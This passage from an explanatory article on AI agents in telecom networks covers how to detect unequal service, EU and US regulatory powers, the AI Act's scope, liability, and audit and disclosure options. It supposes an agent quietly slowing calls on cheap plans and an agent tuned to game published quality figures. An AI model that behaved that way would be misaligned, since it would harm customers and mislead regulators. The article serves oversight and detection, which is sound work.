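1. Buy a cheap plan and an expensive plan from the same operator, as ordinary customers.
2. Put the SIM cards in identical phones, side by side and connected to the same cell.
3. Make the same kind of video call from both phones at the same time, and record the speed and any freezing.
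4. Swap the SIM cards and repeat, so that a difference between the phones can't explain the result.
5. Do this in many places and at different hours.

If the plan makes no difference, each SIM card is equally likely to be the slower one in each pair. The card on the cheap plan would then be slower in at least 15 of 20 pairs only about 2 percent of the time, so that result would be fairly strong evidence of unequal treatment.

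Occasional slowing is harder to catch. Suppose 5 percent of calls are slow because of congestion, and the agent also slows one call in 50 on the cheap plan. If researchers tested the two plans separately, they would need about 2,400 calls on each, by the formula used earlier for canaries. If congestion always slowed both phones together, about 400 pairs of simultaneous calls would be enough, because a call that slowed on only one phone would point to the agent. The real number would probably be in between.

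A difference wouldn't prove that the operator had broken a rule, since operators may sell plans with different speeds. Researchers would have to compare the result with what each customer's contract promised. To test whether an agent favours customers who seem likely to leave, they would also need volunteers with long-standing accounts, because a new SIM card has no history. Neighbourhoods are even harder to compare. Researchers could match them by distance from the mast and number of users, but the operator could always point to some other difference.

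### Who may see the evidence?

In the United States, operators must report large outages to the FCC, but the FCC noted in its 2017 report that it presumes these reports to be confidential. The aim is to protect sensitive and proprietary network information. The public learned what went wrong at AT&T in 2017 and 2024 because the FCC published its own findings. An agent that gave one neighbourhood slightly worse service for a year would probably never trigger an outage report.

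EU regulators have a power better suited to this problem. Under Article 5 of Regulation 2015/2120, a national regulator can require an operator to explain how it manages traffic and capacity, and to justify its traffic management measures. The regulator sets the deadline and the level of detail. It could plausibly use this power to ask for an agent's goals, weights and logs, though that wouldn't give users the right to see them.

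BEREC, the joint body of the EU's national regulators, writes guidelines on applying the rules but leaves enforcement to its members. It has been preparing guidance on 5G slices and planned to adopt it in late 2026, according to Arcep. The European Commission's proposed Digital Networks Act would have BEREC write new guidelines that also cover how to measure the quality of internet service.

In an essay in Arcep's report, Luc Hindryckx of ECTA, which represents operators that compete with the largest companies, calls on regulators to monitor AI in network management and assess whether the current rules still fit.

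### Does the EU's AI Act apply?

The AI Act places its strictest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems. Sharma thinks AI that manages critical telecoms infrastructure probably falls into this group. Article 12 would then require the system to keep logs automatically, and Article 14 would require that people can interpret its output, override it, and stop it with "a stop button or similar procedure". Companies that use high-risk systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months, twice as long as AT&T kept logs in the 2017 case.

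But Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, covers only "safety components" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act's introductory text describes these as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. An agent that shares out capacity among video calls seems to fall outside that description. The case for including an agent that routes emergency calls is stronger, because its failure could endanger lives. The case may be strongest for a guard rail that stops other agents from removing emergency coverage. The law could therefore impose stricter duties on the software that checks an agent than on the agent itself.

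Even where the Act applies, it offers users little. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that high-risk systems help make, but it excludes critical infrastructure, so the nurse couldn't use it to find out why her calls froze.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in Annex III.

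### Who pays when an agent causes harm?

Nokia and Ericsson told Fierce Network that liability for an outage caused by an AI system depends on how the operator deployed the system, the commercial agreements, the authority given to the agent, the law and the facts. Both stressed the value of audit trails for establishing what happened. This is a reasonable answer to whether the operator or the vendor should pay.

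An audit does less for users, who have no part in the agreement between the operator and the vendor. If a vendor's agent cuts off a shop's card payments for a day, the operator may recover money from the vendor without passing any of it to the shop. The shop has to rely on its own contract with the operator, or on consumer or telecoms law. TM Forum holds that the operator remains accountable for what its agents do, which would at least give users one company to pursue.

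Users also have to prove the harm. This is easy after a complete outage, but someone whose calls have been slightly worse for six months has no baseline to compare them with. If the agent followed the operator's instructions, the operator and the vendor may have nothing to dispute and so no reason to open the log.

### Three ways to open the records

Regulators could inspect agents' goals, independent auditors could examine the whole system, or operators could publish the service that different groups receive.

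| Proposal | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulators see goals and weights | An instruction to slow customers on cheap plans | Harm to people the goal leaves out | Trade secrets, and a shortage of experts |
| Independent auditors | Differences between the log, the equipment and users' service | Anything outside the agreed scope of the audit | Cost, and auditors who depend on operators for work |
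| Published results by user group | Worse service for a group, whatever the cause | Groups that nobody measured, and the reason for a gap | Privacy, and exposing weak points to rivals |

Regulators would need more than a list of weights, because the same weight can have very different effects under different goals. A regulator could learn more by submitting invented cases, such as a full cell with 50 callers on different plans, and seeing how the agent divides the capacity. The operator wouldn't have to hand over code, but it would have to show that the regulator was testing the same version that runs on the network.

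Independent auditors could do the slower work of checking logs against equipment and rerunning old decisions. Their value depends on who hires them and what they examine. Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* reports that the two organisations plan to certify how telecoms companies govern AI. An operator could have excellent governance procedures and still give its agent a goal that harms some of its customers. An auditor appointed by a regulator, with the right to publish its findings, would be more useful to those customers.

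Published results would help users most directly. An operator might report the share of evening video calls that fell below 1 Mbit/s, broken down by price plan, area and distance from the mast. Anyone could then see if one group was getting poor service, without having to understand the agent. But an operator could also tune its agent to improve the published figures at the expense of users they don't cover, so the regulator should sometimes measure groups it hasn't announced in advance.

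Regulators could also use published results to decide where to look. If customers on cheap plans had far more frozen calls than their contracts would explain, the regulator could ask for the agent's goals and logs, and send in auditors if the answers didn't match.

Operators and vendors can reasonably object to some of this disclosure, because an agent's weights can reveal which customers a company most wants to keep, and the algorithm may belong to a vendor that sells it to several operators. These are strong reasons not to publish the weights, but weaker reasons not to show them to a regulator in confidence. Operators could also insist on a right of access for regulators when they buy the software.

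Security also justifies keeping some details private. A spammer who knew a filter's exact threshold could stay just below it, and a map of the links that carry emergency calls would help an attacker. Publishing a table that shows customers on cheap plans have more frozen calls would create neither risk.

The risk to users' privacy is harder to avoid. A log detailed enough to explain the nurse's frozen calls would also show that she phones home at 1 a.m. after late shifts. Auditors could use coded identities and let only the nurse, or someone acting for her, connect the record to her name.
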